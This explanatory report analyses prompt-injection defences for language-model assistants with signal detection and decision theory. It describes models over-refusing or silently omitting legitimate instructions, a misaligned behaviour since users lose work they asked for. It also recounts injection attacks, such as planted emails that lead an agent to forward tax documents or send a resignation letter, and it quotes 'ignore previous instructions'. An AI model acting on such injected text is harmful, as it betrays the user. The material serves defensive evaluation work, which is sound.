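# The tradeoff between refusing too much and complying too much in hijack-resistance training

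## Hijacking, the training against it, and the two kinds of error

In most products, a language model receives text from several parties. The company behind the product writes standing instructions, a user types a request, and the model then reads web pages, emails or files that strangers may have written. Hijacking means getting the model to act on an instruction from a source that has no authority to give it, against the wishes of those who do. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker places an instruction in text that the model will read. The attacker can type the instruction into the conversation (direct injection) or put it in a web page or an email (indirect injection). *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) demonstrated indirect injection against Bing's chat assistant and other systems.

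A user might ask an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarise the day's email and do whatever Priya, a colleague, needs for Thursday's meeting. In her email, Priya asks the user to move the meeting to three o'clock and send the agenda to the team. An email from a stranger contains a line telling any AI assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. A good assistant writes the summary, moves the meeting and sends the agenda, but does not forward the tax documents.

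OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) first describes almost the same attack as a hypothetical, then reports one that worked. The company's automated attacker planted an email telling a browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

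Priya's email and the stranger's reach the model by the same route, and both contain instructions. Crude attacks are easy to recognize from phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but better ones avoid them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an injection that outside researchers reported in 2025. Most of it reads like ordinary office mail, with a greeting, a reference to last Thursday's meeting, and a list of action items. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI compares spotting such an email to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. When hostile and legitimate text look this similar, a model can easily avoid one kind of error by making more of the other.

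### Whose instruction wins

The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of sources used to settle conflicts between their instructions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues proposed it in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), where they argued that models were vulnerable because they gave a stranger's text the same priority as text from the application's developer. Their scheme ranked the system message (the developer's standing instructions) above the user, and the user above third-party content such as search results. OpenAI has since separated its own system messages from those of outside developers. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the current order as system, developer, user, tool, where "tool" covers content returned from searches, files or mailboxes.

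Under a ranking, a model should still follow lower-level instructions that fit the higher-level ones. Wallace and colleagues called these instructions aligned, and called those the model should not follow misaligned. For example, if a developer has set up a car-sales assistant, it should speak Spanish when a user asks it to, but it should not obey an order to sell a car for a dollar. They also counted irrelevant instructions as misaligned, such as asking the assistant to explain the Navier-Stokes equation.

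*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule as a procedure on sets. The procedure starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes down the ranking from the top. At each level i, Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy that level's instructions. If Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ share any responses, the procedure keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If they share none, it skips that level's instructions, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

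This procedure lets the attack through if it is applied literally to the inbox. The stranger's instruction doesn't contradict anything the user said, because an assistant can summarise the mail, help Priya and also forward the tax documents. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, has a rule that excludes the instruction. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instruction inside them as information. But a higher-level instruction can delegate authority to them, even implicitly. A user who asks for a new software feature, for example, normally wants the coding assistant to follow the project's README file. In the inbox example, the user delegated authority to Priya's email but not to the stranger's.

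The model therefore has to judge each case. OpenAI tells its models to ignore tool instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. In the remaining cases, the model should make its best guess and prominently flag the assumption. Whether a model tends to follow instructions it should ignore or ignore ones it should follow depends largely on its training examples.

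### How developers train resistance

The oldest approach is supervised training, which shows the model a conversation with the right answer and trains it to reproduce that answer. For aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues cut a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, scattered them across the levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as though it had seen the whole request in one place. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-level instruction. They used a second model, rewarded for confusing the first, to write injections into search results. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on all these examples, adding reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human preferences supply the reward.

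Wallace and colleagues wrote that never following instructions in lower-ranked text would make a model immune to injection but greatly damage its ability to follow instructions. They still assumed that every instruction in web pages and tool results was misaligned, and listed this assumption among the things to refine later. A model that learned it perfectly would resist instructions in both the stranger's email and Priya's.

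In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) instead train on pairs of responses to an input x that contains an injection. The secure response y_w answers the legitimate instruction, and the insecure response y_l answers the injected one. Supervised training minimises −log p(y_w | x), which makes y_w more likely, but a language model has so many possible responses that y_l can stay likely too. Preference training, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form, raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l. Attacks that search by computer for the most effective wording succeeded more than half the time against an earlier supervised defence, while their success rates against SecAlign were mostly below 10%. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies DPO to a five-level hierarchy and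 gives more weight to more serious violations.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts with conflicting instructions, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. Guo and colleagues use short programs as graders. The known risk is that a model can learn to refuse whenever a password comes up, and score well without learning whose instruction to follow. For its Atlas browser, OpenAI continuously trains an attacker by reinforcement learning and retrains the agent on the attacks that succeed. OpenAI reports no figure for how often the retrained agent ignores instructions its user wanted followed.

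A different approach changes the model's input. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a learned marker of its source, so the model doesn't have to infer who wrote what from a few delimiters. The marker helps less with Priya and the stranger, because both their emails would be marked as data.

With any of these methods, if third-party instructions in the training set are always hostile, a model can get a perfect score by resisting everything that looks like an instruction. To learn to tell hostile instructions from legitimate ones, it needs examples of both.

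### Counting the errors

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study decisions under uncertainty, has standard terms for the two kinds of error. In this report, a hijack attempt is the signal and resisting it is the positive response. A model resists when it does not act on the attempt's instruction, whether it refuses the instruction, ignores it or treats it as data.

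| | The model resists | The model does not resist |
|---|---|---|
| **Hijack attempt** | Hit: the tax documents stay put | Miss: the tax documents go to the stranger |
| **Legitimate text** | False alarm: Priya's meeting does not move | Correct acceptance: the meeting moves and the agenda goes out |

The hit rate is the share of hijack attempts that the model resists. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate items that it resists, refuses or drops. Both rates depend on what counts as an item. If an assistant finds the stranger's email and refuses to process any of the inbox, a test that scores whole sessions may record a success. A test that scores each email would record one hit, plus a false alarm for every legitimate message the user wanted handled.

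Refusing the whole task is the most visible false alarm, and defences that only detect injections are prone to it. *BASIS* (2026) examines inputs with injections too weak to change the model's answer. In sentiment classification with the open model Qwen3-8B, detection-only defences rejected nearly all of them, so the user lost correct answers without gaining any protection on those inputs.

An assistant can also do most of the job but skip the part that depended on someone else's instruction. For example, it writes the summary but doesn't move Priya's meeting. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this error in *No More, No Less*. They took tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line, removed a necessary detail from the user's request, and put it in a file the agent would naturally read, next to an irrelevant instruction. They tested six defences against prompt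 injection and found that suppressing the irrelevant instruction often suppressed the necessary one too. The irrelevant instructions are harmless errands that don't come from an attacker, so the benchmark measures selectivity more directly than security.

The last kind of false alarm is harder to notice. Suppose the user had asked only for a summary. The assistant should then not move the meeting, but the summary should still mention that Priya wants it moved. A model that has learned to ignore anything phrased as a command may leave this out, and the summary will still read fluently, with no sign of a gap. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study this omission, known as suppression, in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*. They point out that emails, manuals, contracts and transcripts are full of imperative sentences, and that a translator or editor must keep them all.

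### What attack success rate leaves out

Most tests of these defences report the attack success rate, the share of hijack attempts that work. This is the miss rate, or one minus the hit rate. It is measured only on hijack attempts, so a model that resists everything, including legitimate text, gets a perfect score.

In a test with 100 hijack attempts and 100 legitimate instructions, one model might resist all 200, while another resists 95 of the attempts and 4 of the legitimate instructions. Ranking them by attack success rate puts the first model ahead, at 0% to 5%, even though it is useless as an assistant because it follows no legitimate instructions. The same problem affects comparisons before and after training. If attack success falls from 20% to 5%, the model may have become better at telling attacks from ordinary requests, or it may have become warier of both. Attack success alone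 can't distinguish these explanations. With the false-alarm rate as well, which is the share of legitimate instructions the model resists, one can start to separate sensitivity (d′) from general wariness (the criterion).

Tests of general ability are a poor check for over-refusal, because they seldom contain instructions from third parties. Wallace and colleagues found that their trained model matched the baseline on standard capability benchmarks but did worse on two of their over-refusal tests. One test used harmless questions about the system message, and the other used harmless requests worded like known attacks. They had designed both to target cases where the training might overreach, and did not expect noticeable harm in typical use. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports a similar pattern across defences, with high rejection rates for attacks hiding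 false refusals that depended on the position of text in the prompt, trigger words or topic.

Some tests can't detect when a model wrongly ignores part of its data. Hermon and colleagues give the example of a model that has to list the universities in a passage containing an injected line. If the line says to reply with the word "injected", a model that ignores it and a model that reads it as part of the passage return identical lists. If the line asks what state Stanford University is in, the answers differ. A hijacked model says California, a model that treats the line as data adds Stanford to its list, and a model that ignores the line leaves Stanford out. The last two have the same attack success rate, but only the model that lists Stanford has done the task.

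Mavali and colleagues score an agent by multiplying the rate at which it completes tasks after seeing the necessary instruction by the rate at which it ignores the irrelevant one. This prevents an agent from scoring well by ignoring every instruction it encounters. Such an agent would have a perfect second rate, but its first rate, and therefore its score, would be close to zero.

### Hijack attempts and harmful requests

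"Refusal" can also mean declining a request because helping would be dangerous, such as a request for instructions for building a bomb. An attempt to talk a model out of that caution is a jailbreak. The person attempting it usually has the standing to give instructions, but what they ask for is objectionable. In an indirect hijack, the request itself may be innocent, such as forwarding a document or sending a resignation letter, and the problem is that the wrong person made it. Chen and colleagues build this distinction into their threat model by assuming that the system designer's instruction is benign. OpenAI's *Model Spec* likewise lists being misled by a third party and obeying a harmful user as separate risks.

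Harmful requests and hijacking overlap in practice. Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, which turns a user's harmful request into a conflict between levels of the hierarchy, and found that training on such conflicts also made the model safer. Wallace and colleagues saw declines on over-refusal tests, including one that put jailbreak wording around permitted requests. Evidence about harmful requests therefore helps show whether training against hijacking makes a model overreact to alarming words. It is less useful for estimating the size of the effect, because the right responses differ. A model should decline a request for a bomb, but when it reads the stranger's email, it should carry on with the inbox. Even a low refusal rate doesn't show whether the model moved Priya's meeting or kept her request in the summary.

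## Theory: separating sensitivity from response bias

Signal detection theory has separate formulas for a model's sensitivity and its response bias, or general wariness, and both need only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give these formulas and their assumptions in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. They call the separation of sensitivity from response bias the theory's major contribution to psychology. Their examples include lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury decisions, where people also have to distinguish two kinds of case using imperfect evidence.

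### Two distributions and a cut-off

Suppose an assistant gives each email it reads a score, x, for how much it looks like a hijack attempt. The stranger's request for tax documents scores high, and Priya's request to move a meeting scores low. Scores also vary within each kind of email, because Priya sometimes sounds as if she is giving orders when she writes in a hurry, and a skilled attacker can sound like a colleague. On a graph of x, the legitimate emails form one bell curve, the hijack attempts form another further to the right, and the two overlap. The assistant resists any email that scores above a cut-off, k.

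The hit rate, H, is the share of the hijack curve that lies above the cut-off, k. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of the legitimate curve that lies above k. Lowering k raises both rates. A model can get more hits without more false alarms only if the two curves overlap less.

In the simplest version of the theory, both curves are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The legitimate curve has its mean at 0 and the hijack curve has its mean at d′, so sensitivity is the distance between the means. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and z(p) for the reverse operation, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Then FA = Φ(−k) and H = Φ(d′ − k). Applying z to each side gives z(FA) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, and subtracting the first from the second removes the cut-off:

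d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two means, or k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates, this is:

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

At c = 0, the model errs at the same rate on both kinds of email. It resists more readily when c is negative and less readily when c is positive. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula, which reverses these meanings. Psychologists call a negative criterion "liberal" because the observer says yes readily. Here, saying yes means resisting, so a model with a liberal criterion is wary.

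Moving the cut-off while holding d′ fixed traces the ROC curve, H = Φ(z(FA) + d′), which shows the hit rate at each false-alarm rate. The curve is a straight diagonal when d′ = 0 and bows towards the corner with 100% hits and zero false alarms as d′ grows. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen hijack attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate email. The difference between two such scores has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so AUC = Φ(d′/√2). The AUC runs from 0.5 for a model that cannot tell the two apart to 1 for a model that always can.

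### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model resists 70% of hijack attempts (its hit rate) and 5% of legitimate emails (its false-alarm rate). Two training methods, A and B, each raise the hit rate to 90%. Training A also raises the false-alarm rate to 19%, while Training B leaves it at 5%.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | AUC | Percent correct | Hits ÷ false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
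| Original model | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 82.5% | 14.0 |
| After Training A | 90% | 19% | 2.16 | −0.20 | 0.94 | 85.5% | 4.7 |
| After Training B | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 92.5% | 18.0 |

Both methods cut the attack success rate from 30% to 10%, so they would look equally good in a paper that reported only this figure. But Training A did not change d′, so the model is no better at telling Priya from the stranger. According to the ROC formula, the original model would already have reached 90% hits if its response bias had shifted enough to raise false alarms to 19%. A stricter standing instruction might have produced that shift without any training. The shift may still be worth having if attacks are common or damaging.

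Training B made the model better at telling attacks from legitimate emails. Its criterion, c, also fell from 0.56 to 0.18, although the model resists the same number of legitimate emails as before. c fell because it measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint moved when the curves moved apart. A lower c after training is therefore not enough to show that a model has become warier of ordinary mail. The false-alarm rate measures this directly, as the share of legitimate emails the model resists.

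The last two columns show measures that people often use in place of d′, and they give opposite results for Training A. Percent correct, which here assumes equal numbers of attacks and legitimate emails, rises, while the ratio of hits to false alarms falls sharply. Mavali and colleagues' benchmark uses a score much like the hit rate multiplied by the share of legitimate emails handled properly. That product rises from 0.67 to 0.73 under Training A, so a moderate shift in wariness can raise it too.

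Wixted (2026) argues in *Signal Detection Theory* that every such measure assumes a theory of how the decision works, whether or not its user knows it. He compares two people who take a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces they have seen before and wrongly recognises 16% of new ones. For the other, the figures are 98% and 50%. The first gets 84% of answers right and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.

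The choice of measure has had practical consequences. Police line-ups can show a witness the suspects one at a time or all together. For years researchers preferred showing them one at a time because this gave a higher ratio of correct to false identifications. When Mickes and colleagues compared the two methods using ROC curves in 2012, showing the suspects together performed better.

One language model can also have higher sensitivity but lower accuracy than another. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher d′ than GPT-5.2 (3.29 vs. 2.40), but its predictions were less accurate (80.0% vs. 88.9%). Llama predicted refusal far too readily, with a criterion of −0.86.

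### Telling a real gain from a shift

If hits rise and false alarms do not, as with Training B, the model has improved at that operating point, whatever the shape of the two curves. Showing this does not require calculating d′.

If the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rise, whether sensitivity improved depends on the hit rate the old model could have reached at the new false-alarm rate. An evaluator can trace the old model's ROC curve and see whether the new model's point lies above it. They can also make the old model more cautious, or the new one less cautious, until the false-alarm rates match, and then compare hit rates. The same comparison works when both rates fall.

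One can do this quickly by computing d′ from one pair of rates and using the formula to fill in the rest of the curve. In the worked example, this method gave the original model 90% hits at 19% false alarms. The method assumes that the two distributions have equal spread, but either could vary more, since hijack attempts range from crude to expert and legitimate emails range from lunch plans to legal notices. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) turns the ROC curve into a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the legitimate scores divided by that of the hijack scores. Each row of the next table starts from the same point, 70% hits and 5% false alarms, and gives the hit rate the original model would have at 19% false alarms.

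| Assumption about the original model | Hits at 19% false alarms | Training A's 90% would be |
|---|---|---|
| Hijack attempts vary more (slope 0.6) | 84% | A gain |
| Equal spread (slope 1) | 90% | A pure shift |
| Legitimate emails vary more (slope 1.5) | 95% | A loss |
| All-or-nothing detection, plus guessing | 74% | A large gain |

The last row comes from an older rival to signal detection theory. Wixted describes theories in which the signal is either present or absent, and people who lack it guess. The ROC curve is then straight instead of bowed. A language model might work like this if it relied on one clear marker that text came from outside. A developer would also get the 74% by having the original model resist a random 15% of the emails it would otherwise have accepted. A trained model that scored below 74% at 19% false alarms would therefore be worse than the original model with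 random refusals added, whichever theory is right.

One pair of rates per model is not enough to tell which row applies. Stanislaw and Todorov note that testing the equal-spread assumption requires graded responses, which give several points on the curve. The assumption may not hold for language models. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, put 8,000 factual questions to three small open models under varying settings, for a total of 168,000 trials, and measured how well the probability a model gave its answer separated right answers from wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and two models trained to follow instructions had slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.65. These results are for factual questions, and the slope for hijack attempts could be above or below 1. If it is above 1, a model that has only become warier will show a higher d′, and a developer who tests one point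 before training and one after will wrongly report a gain in sensitivity.

ROC curves can also cross, so one model may do better at a 1% false-alarm rate and another at 30%. AUC averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones no one would accept in an email assistant, so it is more useful to compare models over the range where the product will run.

### Tracing the curve of a model that writes text

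If a detector outputs a score, an evaluator can trace its whole ROC curve from one set of results by moving the cut-off and recounting. An assistant that either forwards tax documents or doesn't gives only one point on that curve. Psychologists have the same problem with people and usually solve it by asking for ratings. If a witness rates their certainty from 1 to 6, a researcher can count ratings of 2 and above as a yes, then 3 and above, and so on. A scale with r ratings gives r − 1 points on the curve.

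The closest equivalent for a model is the probability it assigns to its own behaviour. A developer with access to token probabilities can measure how likely the model is to open its reply with a refusal, or to make the tool call that the email asked for, then use that probability as the score and vary the cut-off. Cacioli built curves this way from the average log-probability of each answer, sorted into 20 bins. The method works less well for errors that appear late in a long task. If a model writes a fluent summary that leaves out Priya's request, for example, its first few words give little sign of the omission.

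Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities. The evaluator runs each email 20 times and counts the runs in which the model resists. The evaluator then sets a threshold from 1 to 20 and treats an email as resisted if its count reaches that threshold. Each threshold gives one point on the ROC curve. If the model nearly always does the same thing with a given email, most counts will be 0 or 20 and the points will bunch together.

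Cacioli tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, could move the cut-off, and found that raising the temperature changed the AUC as well as the criterion. From the lowest setting to the highest, AUC rose by between 0.07 and 0.15, while the share of correct answers fell, in one model from 59.2% to 33.6%. Temperature changed the answers as well as the confidence in them. Evaluators comparing two models should therefore run both at the same temperature.

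Graded prompts are the third option. Wixted describes testing one person under instructions to say "old" freely, then under neutral instructions, then under instructions to say "old" only when sure. An evaluator could similarly give an assistant standing instructions that range from following reasonable requests in emails to ignoring anything in them phrased as an instruction. Each prompt yields an operating point that the developer could ship, unlike a cut-off applied to probabilities after the fact. However, a prompt may change sensitivity as well as the criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found that the change in sensitivity was smaller and less consistent than the change in criterion.

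A forced choice avoids the cut-off. The evaluator shows the model two emails, says that one contains a hijack attempt, and asks which. Stanislaw and Todorov show that the share of correct choices should equal the AUC when neither position has an advantage. However, this measures whether an assistant can recognise an attack when asked to look for one. Nobody asks during ordinary work, so a model could do well on the forced choice and still send the documents.

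### Small samples and perfect scores

Suppose the developer in the worked example tests the original model and the Training B model on 40 hijack attempts and 40 legitimate emails each. The estimated gain in d′ is 0.76, but a standard approximation puts its 95% confidence interval at about −0.4 to 1.9, so the test could not rule out that training lowered d′. With 200 of each, the interval narrows to about 0.2 to 1.3. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because 5% of 40 emails is only two. If both models see the same emails, resampling the emails while keeping both models' results on each one together accounts for the overlap and usually gives a tighter interval.

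Strong models often score 100% on hits or 0% on false alarms, and z is infinite at both values. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common remedy replaces only these extreme rates, changing 0 to 0.5/n and 1 to (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items the rate is based on. The log-linear correction may work better. It adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. Its advocates recommend applying it to every result, even when no rate is extreme. The corrected value for a perfect score depends only on the size of the test. A model that makes no errors on 100 attacks and 100 legitimate emails gets a d′ of 5.2, and one that makes none on 1,000 of each gets 6.6, so comparing the two would be meaningless. Wixted treats a large number of extreme rates as a sign that the test is too easy or too short, and would rather fix the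 test than change the measure.

False alarms need the larger sample, because even a low rate can annoy the user of an assistant that handles thousands of legitimate messages. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% at about n = 3,000. So a developer needs roughly 3,000 benign cases without a false alarm to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, or about 4,700 cases if there is one false alarm. At the same confidence level, 100 cases without a false alarm show only that the rate is below about 3%. The cases also have to be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of 30 emails are much closer to 30 independent cases than to 3,000.

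The choice of emails matters as much as their number, because d′ depends on both the model and the test set. Almost any model can tell crude attacks from bland newsletters. A better test uses matched benign controls, which look like the attack cases but contain no conflict, so resisting them is an error. In Gondil's experiment, GPT-5.2's d′ was 2.40 across all requests but 0.51 on those it refused between 20% and 40% of the time. Part of that drop comes from grouping requests by refusal rate, since inconsistent behaviour is hard to predict, but it still shows how much one model's d′ can change with the choice of cases. Values of d′ from different test sets are therefore not directly comparable.

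### Whether a model has one axis of evidence

The theory gives each email one score, even though a model could respond to many features of it, including the wording, the sender, the relevance to the user's task and the harm that would follow from obeying. An observer can combine any set of features into one number, the likelihood ratio, which is how likely those features are in a hijack attempt compared with a legitimate email. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a version of the theory in which people compare this ratio with a cut-off. Cacioli calls the application of signal detection theory to language models "functional, not literal", meaning that it breaks down performance without describing what happens inside the model.

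The more serious difficulty is that training can change which features the model responds to. Suppose training makes a model react strongly to the phrase "ignore previous instructions" and changes nothing else. Crude attacks move far up the scale, and so does a security newsletter that quotes the phrase, but a well-disguised attack and Priya's email stay where they were. Hits and false alarms both rise across the whole test set, which may look like a general increase in wariness. The false refusals in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, which depended on trigger words, position and topic, fit this explanation better than a shift in a single cut-off. An evaluator can check by computing the hit rate for each kind of attack and the false-alarm rate for each kind of legitimate text. If the changes are concentrated in a few kinds, a single pooled d′ describes the effect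 of training poorly.

A single false-alarm rate also combines different ways of resisting. If training made refusals rarer and omissions more common, a rate that counts both as false alarms might not change. A separate rate for each behaviour would show the difference.

### A precedent: training people to spot misinformation

Psychologists have had a similar argument about training people. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are browser games in which players learn the techniques of misinformation by using them, on the theory that a weak dose protects against later exposure. In most early studies, people rated news items before and after playing. Their belief in fake news fell, and researchers concluded that the games helped people spot it. Researchers gave true news little attention in some of these studies, one of which used 18 fake items and only 3 true ones. Neglecting true news is much like testing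 a hijack defence on attack success rate alone.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these papers with ROC curves. Eight groups played one of the games, and five control groups played Tetris or no game. The table gives the average before-to-after change as Cohen's d, a standardised effect size distinct from d′.

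| | Played the game | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling true from fake (AUC) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (p = .606) |
| Readiness to call any item fake | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (p = .012) |

The players had become more sceptical of all news, with no clear gain in telling true from fake. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also explain how earlier researchers could have read the same data as a sign of better judgement, because belief in fake items had fallen more than belief in true ones. A shift in response bias alone can produce this pattern when the ROC curve is bowed. In the worked example, Training A raised hits by 20 points and false alarms by only 14, with no change in sensitivity.

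*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result with new data. Four teams of students repeated one of the original experiments on 353 people, with more true items. After the game, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. When players were compared with controls, the evidence favoured no difference in sensitivity over a difference by about eight to one.

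One study of 1,002 people in India did find a clear improvement in discrimination, with an effect size of 0.45. Everyone saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, so the second set may simply have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the design with 150 Indian participants but swapped the two sets for half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination. Testing a model on one set of emails before training and another set afterwards has the same problem.

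Researchers on the other side have replied with their own signal detection analyses. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues) added practice with feedback to the game. In their largest experiment of this kind, as Seabrooke and colleagues tabulate it, the shift towards scepticism was 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without, while discrimination improved by only 0.06 with feedback. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) then pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without increasing response bias. An earlier meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found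 that belief in misinformation fell by 0.36 and belief in real information rose by 0.20. Taken at face value, these results show improvement on both kinds of item, so interpreting them doesn't require an ROC curve.

The larger analyses make it hard to argue that inoculation in general only makes people more distrustful. But they cover more kinds of training than the 2023 reanalysis did, so they don't show that its conclusion about those particular experiments was wrong. The evidence for *Bad News* without feedback is still much weaker than the early studies suggested.

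Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe two reasons a person might call more news fake. The person may have begun to demand stronger evidence before believing anything, which moves the cut-off. Or every item may seem more suspect than before, which moves both distributions. This could happen if the game taught them to notice emotional language, which real newspapers use too. Both changes produce the same hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore the same d′ and c. The same ambiguity arises with language models.

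The difference may affect how a developer fixes a model that has become too wary. If training moved the cut-off, changing the standing instructions might be enough to move it back. If training taught the model that imperative sentences are suspicious, Priya's email will still look like an attack, and the model may need new training examples in which instructions from other people are legitimate.

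## Theory: choosing a threshold from base rates and costs

An ROC curve shows which pairs of hit rate and false-alarm rate a model can reach. Choosing the best pair also requires knowing how often hijack attempts arrive and how much harm each kind of error does. Decision theory provides a way to calculate a threshold from this information.

### The cost-minimising rule

Let p be the base rate, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Each cost is how much worse the outcome of the wrong decision is than that of the right one on the same item. If an assistant wrongly ignores Priya's request to move a meeting, F is what the user loses because the meeting did not move, plus the trouble of moving it by hand.

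Suppose an email has probability α of being a hijack attempt, given everything in it. Resisting it is a mistake with probability 1 − α, so resisting has an expected loss of (1 − α)F. Acting on it has an expected loss of αM. Resisting has the lower expected loss when αM > (1 − α)F, or equivalently when α/(1 − α) > F/M.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the left are the odds before anyone read the email, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the email's likelihood ratio. Moving the base rate to the other side gives the rule. The assistant should resist when the likelihood ratio exceeds

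β* = [(1 − p)/p] × (F/M)

This threshold is higher when attacks are rarer or false alarms do more harm, and lower when misses do more harm. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 while developing signal detection theory for electronic signals. β* is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. Lowering the cut-off slightly helps only where the curve is steeper than β*, because only there do the extra hits outweigh the extra false alarms. The National Academies, in an appendix on diagnostic tests, derive the same condition by differentiating the total burden of both errors with respect to the cut-off.

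If the two distributions are normal with equal spread, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at any point is d′ times that point's distance from the midpoint between the means. The criterion c is such a distance, so its best value is

c* = ln β* / d′

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the same result and warn that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal. When F = M, for example, c* maximises the share of correct decisions, which is rarely the goal of an assistant's owner.

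Hermon and colleagues use a version of the rule for a system that must either keep a suspicious piece of text or drop it. The system should drop the text when α exceeds

τ* = C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

C_fid is the cost of losing content that the task needed and C_sec is the cost of a hijack, so they correspond to F and M. Rearranging α/(1 − α) > F/M gives α > F/(F + M), so τ* and β* describe the same rule. τ* leaves out the base rate only because α already includes it. A developer can compare the likelihood ratio with β* or the full probability α with τ*, but comparing τ* with a score that leaves out the base rate would be a mistake.

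Hermon and colleagues contrast a translation system with an agent that can trigger payments. For the translator, dropping a sentence is far worse than keeping a suspicious one, so its τ* is close to 1. The payment agent's τ* is close to 0. They argue that better models will not remove this difference, because a more capable model may find fewer emails ambiguous but still cannot tell from an email what a dropped sentence or a stolen payment costs the business that deployed it.

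The harm from a wrong decision also varies within one deployment. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. The bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains it $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20 because the customer is annoyed. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $2,000 payment when it exceeds about 3%. An assistant could likewise refuse to send files outside the company on weak evidence of a hijack, but require strong evidence before ignoring a request to move a meeting.

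Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A widely used data set on German loans assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. Measuring every cost from the position before the decision is safer. If the assistant ignores an email, nothing changes. If it obeys the stranger, the user loses the secrecy of the tax documents, and M is that loss. If it obeys Priya, the user gains a rescheduled meeting, and F is the loss of that gain.

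### One attack in a thousand

Suppose an assistant has a d′ of 3, higher than that of either trained model in the earlier worked example, and one email in 1,000 is a hijack attempt. The table shows the best operating point under four assumptions about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

| Cost of a miss | β* | c* | Hits | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 2.30 | 21% | 0.007% | 75% |
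| 10 | 99.9 | 1.53 | 49% | 0.12% | 29% |
| 100 | 9.99 | 0.77 | 77% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.00 | 93% | 7% | 1.4% |

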